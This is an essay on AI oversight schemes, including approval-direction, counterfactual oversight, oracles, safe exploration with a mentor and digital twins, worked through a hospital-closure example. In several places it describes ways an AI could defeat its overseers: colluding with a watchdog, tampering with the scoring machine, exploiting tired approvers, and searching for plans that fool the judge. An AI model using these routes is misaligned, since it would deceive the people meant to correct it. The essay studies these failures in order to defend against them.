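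Let a be an action, s an answer the board might give, and U how good the action is by the standard of what the board would endorse. The value of a question is

E[ max E(U | a, s) ] − max E(U | a),

where each maximum is over the actions and the outer average is over the answers. The first part is what the AI can expect if it hears the answer before it chooses. The second is the best it can expect if it chooses now. An answer that couldn't change the choice is worth nothing, however interesting it is.

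Suppose the AI thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the board would endorse closing the small emergency department. Closing is worth 10 points if the board would endorse it and −20 if it wouldn't, because the staff would be hard to win back. Keeping the department open is worth 0. Closing without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, so the AI keeps it open.

The AI could instead give the board a full briefing and ask whether it favours closure. Suppose that 80 percent of the time, the answer to this broad question matches what the board would endorse, and the AI closes the department only if the board says yes. It then closes the department rightly 48 percent of the time and wrongly 8 percent of the time, so the question is worth 0.48 × 10 − 0.08 × 20 = 3.2 points.

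But a full briefing might corrupt the board's judgement. If the chance of that is 5 percent and the damage would be 40 points, because it spreads to later decisions, the expected loss is 2 points and the question's net worth falls to 1.2. The AI could instead ask a narrow question, such as whether a drive 35 minutes longer would be acceptable if the hill villages had their own ambulance. The answer is a weaker guide to the whole decision. If it is right only 70 percent of the time but asking does no harm, the question is worth 0.42 × 10 − 0.12 × 20 = 1.8 points, so the AI should ask it instead of the broad one. The broad question would be better only if its risk of corruption were below 3.5 percent.

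Several narrow questions together can be worth nearly as much as the broad question would be without its risk. If the AI asks three and the overseer's mistakes on them are independent, the majority answer is right 78.4 percent of the time and the set is worth 2.98 points. Following one narrow question with the broad one doesn't help. After a yes, the broad question would add exactly 2 points, just enough to offset its risk, and after a no it would add only 0.7.

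With these stakes, a question that the board answers correctly with probability q is worth 14q − 8 points. The formula gives a negative number when q is below about 57 percent, but the question is then worth zero, because the AI would keep the department open whatever the board said. A perfectly reliable answer is worth 6 points, so the AI should never give up more than that to consult the board, however many questions it asks.

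All these figures depend on the AI's estimates. If it were 95 percent sure that the board would endorse closure, it would close the department whether the board answered the broad question yes or no. It would therefore see no value in asking, even if its confidence were misplaced and the answer might have corrected it. This is one reason to consult the real person at random now and then. The 5 percent risk of corruption is even harder to estimate, since nobody has a good measure of corruption. An AI that judged the outcome by how pleased the board was afterwards would miss this harm, because a corrupted board may be content.

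### Questions that a person can answer

In the hospital example the board's accuracy was fixed, but an AI can often get more accurate answers by asking an easier question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) studied robots that learn what a person wants by showing her two movements and asking which she prefers. Suppose a robot thinks that any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely to be the one she wants. It might ask her to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, which divides the possibilities in half, but she won't be able to see the difference.

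Volume removal, a popular method at the time, favoured questions of this kind because it sought answers that would rule out the most possibilities. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by the method's own measure, no question scores higher than asking the person to compare a movement with itself. The method had worked in practice only because the search usually settled on another question before finding this useless one.

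Their alternative was to choose the question with the highest information gain,

H(answer) − E[ H(answer | preferences) ],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty, averaged over the preferences she might have. A question scores well if the robot can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

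If the hospital's AI asks whether the new signs should be blue or green, it can't predict the answer, but the board would choose more or less at random, so the gain is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If it asks whether a death in the hills counts the same as a death in the city, and every plausible board would say yes, both terms are close to zero, and so is the gain. If it asks whether the plan may rely on an ambulance that nobody has paid for yet, the AI considers yes and no equally likely, while the board, whichever view it holds, would express that view 95 percent of the time. The second term is then 0.29 bits, and the gain is 0.71 bits.

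Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking questions. They score each question by the information gained minus the burden of asking it, such as the time it takes to answer. The robot should stop once every remaining question has a negative score. This is safe because information has diminishing returns, so if no single question is worth asking now, no series of questions will be either.

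That rule doesn't carry over to decisions. A question that the board answers correctly 55 percent of the time is worth nothing to the closure decision by itself. Two such questions with independent mistakes are worth about 0.2 points together, because two yeses are just enough to justify closing. An AI can also gain many bits of information about the board's taste in waiting-room furniture without improving its plan at all. So information gain is a good way to find questions that people can answer, but the AI still has to check whether the answers matter to the decision.

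In simulations of four tasks, each with 100 randomly drawn sets of preferences, robots that used information gain learned faster and got fewer wrong answers. Allowing the simulated people to answer "about equal" reduced wrong answers further. The researchers then tested the method on real people, 15 with a simulated car and a simulated throwing machine and 12 with a real robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in a random order. They found the information-gain questions easier, and in the two simulated tasks they preferred the behaviour the robot had learned from those questions. These studies were small and the choices simple, but they support the idea that a machine can learn more from an easy question than from one that is more informative in theory.

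The method assumes that the chance a person picks an option rises exponentially with how much she values it, so it treats a question as hard only when its options are almost equally good. The board might find a question hard for another reason, such as having to weigh the villagers' safety against everybody else's. An easy question can also be a bad one. If the AI asked whether to "abandon" the hill villages, nearly every board would say no at once. If the AI foresees this, the formula gives the question almost no value. Otherwise, the AI will treat a quick and confident no as strong evidence of what the board wants.

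A language model could use the same formula for questions in ordinary English. It could write many candidate questions, simulate boards with different priorities, and choose a question that different boards answer differently but each board answers consistently. The choice would be only as good as the simulated boards. The CharacterFlywheel developers' experience with thumbs-up clicks suggests that commercial training may also discourage models from asking questions.

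### A second AI that decides when to call the person

An AI that chooses its own questions can avoid the ones that would expose its mistakes. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano gives the choice to a second AI that gains from finding those mistakes. Each time the system has to act, it goes through these steps:

1. The first AI, A, proposes an action. About 99 percent of the time, the system simply carries it out.
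2. The rest of the time, a second AI, B, decides whether to challenge the proposal. If B lets it pass, the system carries it out and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges it, the system calls the overseer. She gives A a score of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and gives B +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
4. The system drops the proposal and asks A for another.

If the hospital's AI takes 1,000 actions a day, B sees about ten of them and the board sees only those that B challenges. A gets a score only after a challenge, so it learns in training to propose whatever would score best if challenged. B expects to gain from a challenge when it thinks the overseer is more likely than not to agree with it.

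The overseer can get help from other AIs that follow the same steps, except that they never skip the second step, so B can always challenge their proposals.

Scores of only +1 and −1, however, do not reflect the stakes, as with the simpler ratings in Christiano's example of the bridge. By the figures above, there is a 60 percent chance that the board would endorse closing the department, so A expects to score 0.2 for proposing it and does so. If the board counts a challenge as appropriate only when the proposal is bad, B expects to lose 0.2 by challenging and keeps quiet. The department then closes, although closing it loses 2 points on average. Scaling the scores to the possible loss would help here too, or the board could reward B whenever the question was worth asking, even if the proposal turned out to be good.

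The protocol deters bad proposals but catches few of them, much as ticket inspections on a train deter fare-dodgers. A bad proposal that A makes once has about a 99 percent chance of going through. That is tolerable when A makes thousands of small, similar decisions, because the occasional penalty improves the later ones, but the protocol is a poor way to prevent a single irreversible closure. The share of proposals that go to B would have to rise with the stakes.

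Christiano's scheme depends on three hopes. The first is that an AI can explain its choices almost as well as it can make them, which he recognised was a lot to ask. For example, it is much easier to train a drone to fly well than to explain why a particular motor command was right. The second is that, with enough help, the overseer can judge those explanations as if she were as clever as the AIs. The third is that the AI making proposals can't find ones that are useless but immune to criticism.

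Christiano was least sure about the last of these. B can rebut a lie, but it can't undo a threat to the overseer or an attack that makes her computer register approval before B has taken part. An earlier version of the scheme passed everything through a slightly less intelligent "watchdog" program before the overseer saw it. He dropped the watchdog when he realised the cleverer AIs might communicate with it through the material it was checking, and he called this a possible "omen of surprises to come".

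### Guarantees for an AI that asks for help

Most proofs that a machine learning program will learn to act well assume that it can recover from any mistake, and so can safely try everything. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses "trap" for a state that permanently ruins the program's results. If one switch gives rewards forever, another ends all rewards, and nothing shows which is which, no program can be sure of learning the difference safely without help.

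Kosoy's program can hand any decision to an adviser, who then acts in its place. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves, and drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. At intervals it picks a hypothesis at random, giving more probable ones a better chance, and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take the same action under every hypothesis still on the list. If any hypothesis rules this out, the action might be unsafe, so the program lets the adviser decide.

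Under Kosoy's theorem, the program's average loss, compared with the best possible behaviour, approaches zero as it plans further into the future. The program also rarely asks for help. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the upper limit on total loss grows about eightfold, while the upper limit on requests only doubles. The adviser must be "sane", meaning it never enters a trap and always has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The adviser doesn't have to be good at choosing among the safe actions, so the program can become much better than its adviser.

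A board would find it hard to meet this condition, because it may well vote to close a department that should stay open, and a mistaken closure is the kind of trap the program relies on the board to avoid. The proof also covers only worlds with a finite number of states and actions.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows far more complicated worlds. The agent gives a probability to each of many possible worlds and considers the most likely ones until they cover a fraction β of its belief, such as 95 percent. It then chooses the plan with the best worst-case result across these worlds. Before acting, it draws one possible world and one guess about its mentor's behaviour at random from its beliefs. The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor would do clearly better in that world than the agent's own cautious plan, or if even the agent's best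 plan might earn nothing.

In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor, and its chance of asking for help approaches zero. Cohen and Hutter also prove that if β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the one to cause an event that has never happened before, even if nobody has listed the dangerous events in advance.

The proof imagines a twin of the real world in which everything is the same until the event happens, after which the agent earns nothing for ever. No observation can distinguish the twin from the real world until the event has happened. A sufficiently pessimistic agent therefore keeps taking the twin seriously, and it either avoids the event or leaves the decision to the mentor. The probability that it causes the event is at most

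(1 − β) / w,

where w is the probability the agent gave to the twin at the start. If w is 1 in 100, a β of 0.95 guarantees nothing, but a β of 0.9999 keeps the risk to 1 percent.

If the hospital's AI has never closed a department, it would leave its first closure to the board. It would be just as cautious about good things that have never happened, such as opening the heart unit. The guarantee prevents a catastrophe only if the mentor can be relied on not to cause one. Cohen and Hutter point out that this differs from relying on the mentor to notice a danger and step in. A board might never cause a complicated disaster itself, yet fail to recognise one in someone else's plan. Nobody could run this agent in a realistic world, because the calculations are too large. The theorems also give no figure for how long the agent takes to catch up with its mentor.

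In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) avoid those large calculations by not weighing up whole possible worlds. They score each decision by its chance of avoiding catastrophe and multiply the scores, so small risks accumulate, as they did over the board's twenty answers.

The paper's first result is that, in the worst case, any program that asks about a smaller and smaller share of its decisions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if its mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into so many small sections that the program never asks about most of them, and the right action in one section gives no clue about the next. The program therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess is only slightly dangerous, but the program makes so many that the risk accumulates.

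The outlook is much better if the mentor's rule comes from a known family simple enough for ordinary learning programs to learn. For that case, Plaut and colleagues give a program that asks about an ever smaller share of its decisions, while its total added risk of catastrophe over the mentor's falls towards zero. The program mostly follows a standard learning method and asks the mentor at random from time to time. It also asks whenever the present situation is too unlike every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the program is considering.

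This works only if similar situations call for similar actions. Write m(x) for the mentor's action in situation x, and μ(x, a) for the chance that action a avoids catastrophe there. The assumption is that, for some fixed number L and any two situations x and x′,

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′.

An action the mentor took in a nearby situation is almost as safe in the current one as the action she would choose now. Suppose the AI has seen the board safely close a department in a town on a plain, and is now considering whether to close one of the same size in the hills. If its measure of distance leaves out the hills, the two cases look almost identical, and it closes the second department without asking.

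Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended the result from avoiding catastrophe to doing the job well, which the earlier paper had left as an open problem. The program's average performance approaches the mentor's, although it gets only one attempt and never sees its own rewards. The number of questions over T decisions grows roughly as

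T to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2),

where n is the number of features needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants, a program that makes a million decisions asks about 32,000 times if one feature is enough. With ten features it asks about 530,000 times, or on more than half of its decisions, and a hospital has many more than ten relevant features.

Plaut and colleagues say their program isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of distance, which is much like needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and nobody has one. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded decisions could greatly reduce the number of questions. The board's old minutes might provide these decisions for routine matters, but not for its first closure.

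Their guarantees also depend on the mentor. If the mentor will eventually cause a catastrophe, the program may too, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest giving up an application for which no safe mentor exists. They and Kosoy also assume that the helper's response depends only on the situation, so the thousandth request gets as good an answer as the first. Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to change as events unfold, but their agent is safe only if she stays safe. None of these theorems accounts for how being asked affects the helper, so we can't use them to determine whether the board would still be fit to answer after half a million questions.

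### When people have to answer too often

Developers of AI agents already face this problem. Many agents ask permission before they act, and users who receive one request after another start approving them without paying much attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses this "approval fatigue" as part of a wider argument that overseeing AI agents erodes the abilities that oversight requires.

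The person has to pursue her own goal while checking the agent's steps, following its plan and anticipating problems, and the material arrives faster than she can read it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced programmers who trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct because it had passed its tests. Over time, a person who leaves the work to the agent gets less practice at it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that as an automatic system improves, its operator becomes less prepared for the rare occasions when she has to take over.

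Even a trivial question tires the board and makes its later answers less reliable. Suppose a fresh board would answer the broad question about closure correctly 80 percent of the time, and each routine question asked beforehand lowers this by half a percentage point. Each routine question then reduces the value of the broad question, given by the formula 14q − 8, by 0.07 points, and after 46 of them the broad question is worth nothing.

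The board's exhaustion does more harm if the AI doesn't notice it. Suppose the board approves every request, but the AI still believes that 80 percent of the board's answers are right. The AI will then close the department every time it asks and lose 2 points on average, whereas it would have lost nothing by not asking.

Training can make the problem worse. If developers count approvals as successes, an agent can learn to write confident summaries and simplified plans that a tired person will accept. It may also learn which faults she is unlikely to look for. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and report no experiment of their own. Some of the evidence they cite is indirect, such as early findings of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The case for approval fatigue is stronger than the case for lasting damage to people's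 skills.

The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It replies that a person only has to judge what a search engine returns, but has to authorise an agent's actions while it is still working. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't learn the new task. The paper's reply to those who expect better explanations to solve the problem is more convincing. A person who has stopped reading requests closely probably won't read the explanations closely either, and an explanation can itself lead her to settle on a view too early.

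The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for example, has an "auto mode" that the company describes as a safer way to skip permissions. It makes sense to remove requests whose answers would never change what the agent does, but a high approval rate doesn't show which requests those are. People might approve nearly everything because nearly everything is harmless, or because they have stopped looking. An automatic rule based on their past approvals would also copy any approvals they gave without looking.

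Mitchell and colleagues recommend deciding beforehand what an agent may do by itself, to save people's attention for matters that need their judgement. They also suggest grouping related actions so a person can review them together. The board would then have fewer interruptions and could see how the pieces of the closure plan fit together, but a large bundle brings back some of the risks of a long briefing.

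Another suggestion is for people to record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. This would suit the board, since it takes only a minute and gives the AI an answer that its recommendation can't have influenced. Breaks and rotation would help too. The seven members could take turns answering routine questions so that all of them are fresh for the important ones.

To find out how reliable the answers still are, the hospital could plant a few known errors among the plans and count how many the board catches. If the board misses half of them, the AI shouldn't treat the board's approvals as 80 percent reliable, and the chair should probably end the meeting. The board would have to agree to this in advance, because otherwise its adviser would be deceiving it. Records of who missed what could also end up in performance reviews, a danger Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. They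 also cite early evidence that people may dislike systems that make them rely less on the machine, so a board that could switch these safeguards off might well do so.

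## Predicting what the person would have said

Even a well-rested board can't rule on a thousand actions a day. For nearly everything it does, the hospital's AI has to predict the board's counterfactual judgement, which is what the board would have said if asked. Approval-direction depends on these predictions, so it matters a good deal how the AI learns to make them and how anyone would notice if they were wrong.

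### A coin toss before each decision

Christiano proposed a procedure that keeps a person in what he called the counterfactual loop. Whenever the AI needs the overseer's judgement, it goes through these steps:

1. It tosses a biased coin that very rarely comes up heads.
2. On heads, it sends the overseer the question with the relevant context, and she answers in her own time. On tails, it asks nobody.
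3. Either way, it predicts the answer she would eventually give after heads, and acts on that prediction.
4. When a real answer arrives, the AI learns from any difference between the answer and its prediction.

The AI acts on its prediction even when the coin lands heads, because the real answer may take weeks. Before an irreversible step, such as sending redundancy notices to the department's staff, it would be wiser to wait for that answer.

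Christiano's illustrative chance of heads is 0.001 percent, or one in 100,000, so ten million decisions would lead to about 100 consultations. A board would need about 167,000 hours to spend one minute on each of the ten million decisions, but only about 300 hours to spend three hours on each consultation.

But at 1,000 actions a day, the hospital's AI would get heads only about once every 100 days, too rarely to teach it much. Christiano expected many similar systems to share the answers they collect, and he thought a weak AI would have to ask more often than a strong one. If the hospital's AI asked about 0.1 percent of its actions, the board would get about one question a day. Christiano also wanted the overseer to answer often enough to stay in practice.

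This may sound like guesswork about an imaginary world, but it is an ordinary conditional prediction, like the chance of rain given a west wind. If x is the situation and R is the overseer's rating, the AI estimates

E(R | x, heads).

A few tosses do come up heads, so the AI gets real answers to compare with its estimates.

The AI has to choose at random which plans to take to the board. If it consulted the board only about plans that had drawn complaints, it would learn what the board says about unpopular plans and be too pessimistic about the rest. The AI learns more from each question chosen for its value, but those questions don't show how often it is wrong overall, so the board should probably answer some of both kinds.

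In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this with the usual way of building a learning program, in which developers label some examples, train the program and release it. The examples may go out of date or contain a misleading coincidence. For instance, if the board approved every past proposal that the finance director presented, the AI may have learned to look for her name. In Christiano's scheme, the AI makes its decision before the coin determines whether the case becomes a training example. If the AI can't predict the coin, it can't tell which cases the board will review, so an AI that behaves well on the reviewed cases should behave well on the rest. Christiano thought this was more protection than most systems need, but he wanted to know whether an efficient and nearly foolproof method existed.

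The protection applies to average behaviour. If all 100 answers match the AI's predictions, the board can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3 percent of the predictions are wrong. That still allows almost 300,000 wrong predictions in ten million. The toss, like the random challenges in Christiano's scheme with two AIs, is a weak defence against a single bad decision, so heads should be more likely when the stakes are high. The AI may know the odds, as long as it can't foresee the toss.

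When something goes wrong, the board can at least work out why by asking itself whether it would have approved the action. If it would have, real oversight would have failed too, and if not, the prediction was wrong.

### Keeping the prediction out of sight

When the coin comes up heads, the board has to answer without seeing the AI's prediction. Otherwise members may adopt the prediction, as they might adopt "nine in ten" for the beds, and the AI would count it as correct.

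Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe a remedy for forecasts that make themselves come true. An oracle is an AI that does nothing but answer questions. In their design, a random event called an erasure occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everybody. An automated system waits for the real outcome, compares it with the hidden answer and rewards the oracle. The rest of the time, people read the answer and the oracle gets no reward. Its reward is

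I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule, such as −(F − o)², that gives the best expected score to an honest forecast. Only hidden answers earn anything, so the oracle does best by giving E(F | erasure), the value it expects if nobody reads its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If the public saw it, a company earned 70 percent of what it would otherwise have earned, plus 60 percent of the forecast. A company on course to earn 6 would earn 7.8 if the oracle publicly forecast 6. An oracle rewarded for accurate public forecasts should forecast 10.5, because the company would then earn 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast the hidden cases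 almost perfectly, but its forecasts stayed wrong when people read them. That would be a serious defect for a company's investors, but it is what we want for the board, because the AI should predict the view members hold before it has influenced them.

Wei Dai explains the link to ordinary machine learning in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. People can read and answer the question, as long as the AI's answer stays hidden until a simple program compares it with theirs. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the model the AI uses for planning. This avoids hiding real answers, but an imagined erasure doesn't by itself produce a real answer from the board, so the AI would need some other way to check its predictions.

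A leading question could still distort the answer even when the prediction is hidden, so somebody other than the AI should set the question's format beforehand. Other AIs can also distort the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against putting an erased question to a second oracle, because the first oracle may then predict a world that the second has influenced. A board member who asks a chatbot what to think before she answers creates a similar problem.

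Dai lists several remaining dangers. One is that the AI might correctly predict that someone hostile will control the answers. If it expects the private ambulance firm to break into the board's computer next month, it will act today on what it predicts the firm will type. Another is that a rough imitation of a person may resemble someone with different values.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objected that a physical machine has to calculate the score, and a capable AI may look for ways to tamper with that machine. Dai at first thought that a simple, isolated comparison would make this much less likely. But even an AI that cares about the true difference between its prediction and the board's answer could reduce that difference by changing the answer. Training would have to produce an AI that ignores its influence over the answer, and nobody in the discussion knew how to ensure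 that.

### Which version of the board?

The hospital's AI could predict what members would say if someone stopped them in the corridor this morning, what they would decide after an afternoon with the files, or what they would conclude if they knew every relevant fact and reasoned without error or fatigue. The corridor reply is the hastiest form of approval. Philosophers have argued for decades about the last kind, ideal reflection, which sounds like the purest form of endorsement.

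According to ideal-adviser theories in ethics, what is good for a person is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of herself would want for her as she actually is. In a 1986 example from the philosopher Peter Railton, a sick traveller craves milk because he doesn't realise he is dehydrated. A better-informed version of him would want him to drink clear fluids instead. These theories therefore explain how people can be mistaken about their own good without making somebody else the judge of it.

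David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that there could be such an adviser. Sobel argued that she would need to know what each possible life is like to live, but that some lives feel as they do only to a person who hasn't known the others. Someone who remembers twenty years of night shifts in a hospital can't experience life in the hills as a villager who never thinks about hospitals does. Rosati added that so much knowledge and experience would change the adviser's personality. It is then unclear why her wishes should have any authority over the person she used to be.

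Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed a similar ideal for humanity as a whole. A superintelligent AI would do what people would want if they knew more, could think faster, were closer to the people they wish they were and had matured together, as far as their wishes then agreed. He starts with a simple case in which Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. In a clear sense, Fred wants box B.

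Yudkowsky measures how far such a prediction goes beyond the person's actual decision by how hard it would be to explain to that person as they are now. If the board approves the closure because it wrongly thinks somebody has paid for the extra ambulance, the AI can explain in one sentence why it expects the board to change its mind. Suppose the AI also predicts that the board would stop caring about journey times after ten years of moral philosophy. Today's members would find that baffling, and the AI shouldn't close the department on the basis of that prediction.

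He wanted distant predictions to count much more as warnings than as instructions. If the predictions of a person's wishes were too uncertain or contradictory, the AI should call a programmer or shut down instead of guessing. He also thought that someone helping another person should go no further than the person being helped would readily agree to.

Christiano preferred a few hours of reflection at a desk because he worried that long reflection changes people's motives. He also thought the result of a few hours would be easier to predict, and that overseers could move gradually to longer or stranger kinds of reflection, with AI help at every stage. Real consultations are rare, so the board can spend an afternoon on each and check whether the AI predicted its answer correctly, which nobody can do for a prediction about ideal reflection. Christiano suggested a direct test in which researchers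 record what led up to a decision and then see whether an AI or a person better predicts the result of lengthy deliberation.

More thought doesn't always make a judgement safer. In a discussion of Dai's ideas, one commenter said that instinct is the real safety check, because people who follow a grand theory of society can conclude that they should kill a whole class of people, even though they would instinctively feel that this is wrong. Dai answered that instincts come from a narrow range of experience and don't settle, for example, whether you may shut down a computer game that has accidentally evolved creatures that seem conscious, if you save it first. Dai later suggested using instinct and reflection to check each other. This seems right for the hospital. If the AI predicts that the board would recoil from a plan if asked about it in the corridor, but approve it after studying it for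 an afternoon, it should take the plan to the real board.

### Short questions that nobody really asks

Stuart Armstrong's proposal in *One-step hypothetical preferences* stays closer to the person as she is. The AI estimates how she would react to some brief event, such as a friend's question or an email, that makes her compare two outcomes and prefer one. The event has to be the first of its kind in a short period, perhaps a week, so that no earlier question has changed her view. She doesn't have to reply, because only her judgement matters.

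Let H be the set of possible brief events, and J(h) the judgement she would make if the event h came first. The AI tries to estimate J(h) for every h in H, starting each time from the same unchanged person. A real board member who answered forty versions of a question would get tired and annoyed, and the first few would probably influence her later answers, but the AI can predict each reply as if she had heard none of the other versions.

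Some of the questions would be new to her. Armstrong's examples include unfamiliar moral puzzles and whether Neanderthals should have human rights if someone discovered a tribe of them today. He regards predicting her answers to these as the first small step towards Yudkowsky's ideal, because it means working out what she would think about a new problem if she were no smarter than she is now.

The predicted answers will often conflict. In *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, Armstrong (2019) imagines predicting what someone would pay for a small violin. Her answers average about 5.5, but they vary with the time of day and whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI that knew the whole pattern could ask whether her liking for handmade things is deep or fleeting. An AI that had to question her in person would get one or two useful answers before her attitude to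 the violin changed.

A reader of that example asked why the later answers should be the spoiled ones, since thinking longer usually improves an opinion. This is a good objection, because the board's first reaction to a closure plan may well be its worst. Another reader asked whether the method finds preferences that people already have or forces them to invent some, and Armstrong replied that it does a bit of both. He thought the pattern of conflicting answers would still contain a lot of information.

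So one-step questions seem more useful for testing a question's wording than for making the decision. If the AI predicts that using the word "abandon" is the only change of wording that would reverse a member's answer, it can leave that word out. If almost any change would reverse her answer, she probably has no settled view yet.

### Searching for a plan the judge will like

An AI that predicts the board's judgement of ordinary plans very well can still go badly wrong when it uses those predictions to choose a plan, because the highest-rated plan out of millions is unlikely to be ordinary. It may have the top rating because it is the best, or because it happens to fool the judge.

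Armstrong illustrates this with an evil AI that people have partly confined. It can only design future worlds, show them to human inspectors and create the ones they approve. It would design what Armstrong calls a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering in details too complicated to inspect. Even without an evil AI, a thorough search for whatever inspectors would rate highest might find a siren world by accident.

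Armstrong accepted that truly wonderful worlds may outnumber siren worlds. But a search for the highest rating will favour what he calls marketing worlds, where everything serves to impress the inspector. A good world will probably get a lower rating, because people there don't spend all day proving that they are happy.

The same thing can happen with closure plans. Suppose one plan in 100 is excellent, and one in a million would fool the predicted board into giving it the highest rating of all. An AI that rates 1,000 plans at random will almost certainly find an excellent one, and has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding one that fools the board. If it rates five million, that chance rises to 99 percent, and the AI will choose such a plan if it finds one. If excellent plans were rarer than misleading ones, no amount of searching would be both useful and safe.

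Armstrong suggests accepting the first plan that is good enough, or choosing at random among all such plans. If 10,000 of a million plans are acceptable and one of those is misleading, a random choice has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it. He also suggests searching a smaller set, such as the roughly 33 million combinations of 25 important yes-or-no decisions. A critic correctly replied that settling for a lower rating doesn't make a plan better in the respects that the rating misses. But it does avoid the extreme cases where the rating is least reliable.

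Predicting the board makes this problem worse in one way. A real board might look at a dozen plans, too few to give anyone much chance of finding its blind spots by trial and error, but an AI could try five million plans on a predicted board overnight. It would also find plans that exploit errors in the prediction, including some that the real board would reject at once.

One reply is to rate single actions instead of whole plans. If a plan has ten steps with 20 options each, there are about ten trillion possible plans. An AI that settles each step before moving on has to rate only 200 actions, and the description of one action leaves less room to mislead the judge. The AI could still choose an action because its description is misleading, and steps that the board would approve one by one can add up to a plan it would hate. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out a similar risk in another of their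 designs, where an oracle can choose only from a list of safe answers, because the combined answers of two such oracles may be dangerous.

Christiano also wants the overseer to be smarter than whatever proposes the actions, which is a central aim of iterated amplification. This should help, because a smarter overseer is harder to fool. But even a stupid process will find her weak points if it makes enough attempts, so the search still needs limits.

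Christiano's most interesting reply is to make the AI's own reasoning approval-directed too. The AI would then choose how to look for plans by predicting which methods the overseer would approve of. A board that can't recognise a misleading plan can still easily reject the method "try five million versions until we say yes". Critics answered that this only moves the overseer's mistakes down a level, and that the AI needs some way of judging methods before it has an approved one. Christiano answered the second objection by saying that the lowest-level steps in any design, including a goal-directed one, just follow their code.

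The critics are right that mistakes can survive at the lower level, but the reply still has some force, because there are far fewer methods than plans and people can judge methods more easily. Training is a bigger difficulty. If developers train the AI by rewarding high predicted ratings, training itself becomes a search for whatever the predicted board likes, and it may produce an AI that exploits the board's mistakes even though nobody approved that method.

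### How well models predict particular people

Researchers have begun to test such predictions with digital twins, which are language models that answer questions as a particular person would. Two early studies looked encouraging. In one, twins based on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people predicted their answers to a large social survey 85 percent as accurately as the people reproduced those answers when asked again. In the other, twins based on written answers from more than 2,000 people were 72 percent accurate. The people themselves matched their earlier answers only about 82 percent of the time, so the twins were 88 percent as accurate as they were. This inconsistency in people's own answers limits how accurate any prediction could be.

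Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited people from the second study back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The new studies measured 164 outcomes, including attitudes toward hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. The researchers gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, then asked it the same new questions. They compared the twins with models that had less information and with random answers.

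| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here depends on how far apart the two answers are. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. This measure is forgiving, because always guessing the middle would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly over a scale. The accuracy of the twins did not differ significantly, in the statistical sense, from that of the models that had only demographic facts.

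Correlation measures how well the model can tell people apart, and the full record did improve it. But a correlation of 0.197 means the twins' answers account for only about 4 percent of the variation between people. An AI with this accuracy could predict roughly what people in general think about closing emergency departments, but very little about how this particular board's views differ from theirs.

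The interview study reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across the questions each person answered. A twin can score well on that measure by giving the answers that nearly everybody gives. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compares four models' answers to a 44-item personality questionnaire with people's own, and reports accuracy, correlation by item and correlation by profile separately. Anyone who offers the board a predicted version of itself should also report these three measures separately.

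Peng and colleagues also found that twins relied on stereotypes, varied less than real people and were too rational. In the earlier study of written answers, twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects that appeared in people. If the AI tests a question on a predicted member who is more rational than the real one, the predicted member may not react to the word "abandon" at all, and the AI would wrongly conclude that the word is harmless.

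The twins also mispredicted group averages. Their average answer differed from the people's average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which makes them roughly as informative about the average as a sample of ten people. The hospital would learn more about what the 3,000 hill villagers think by asking thirty of them than by using twins.

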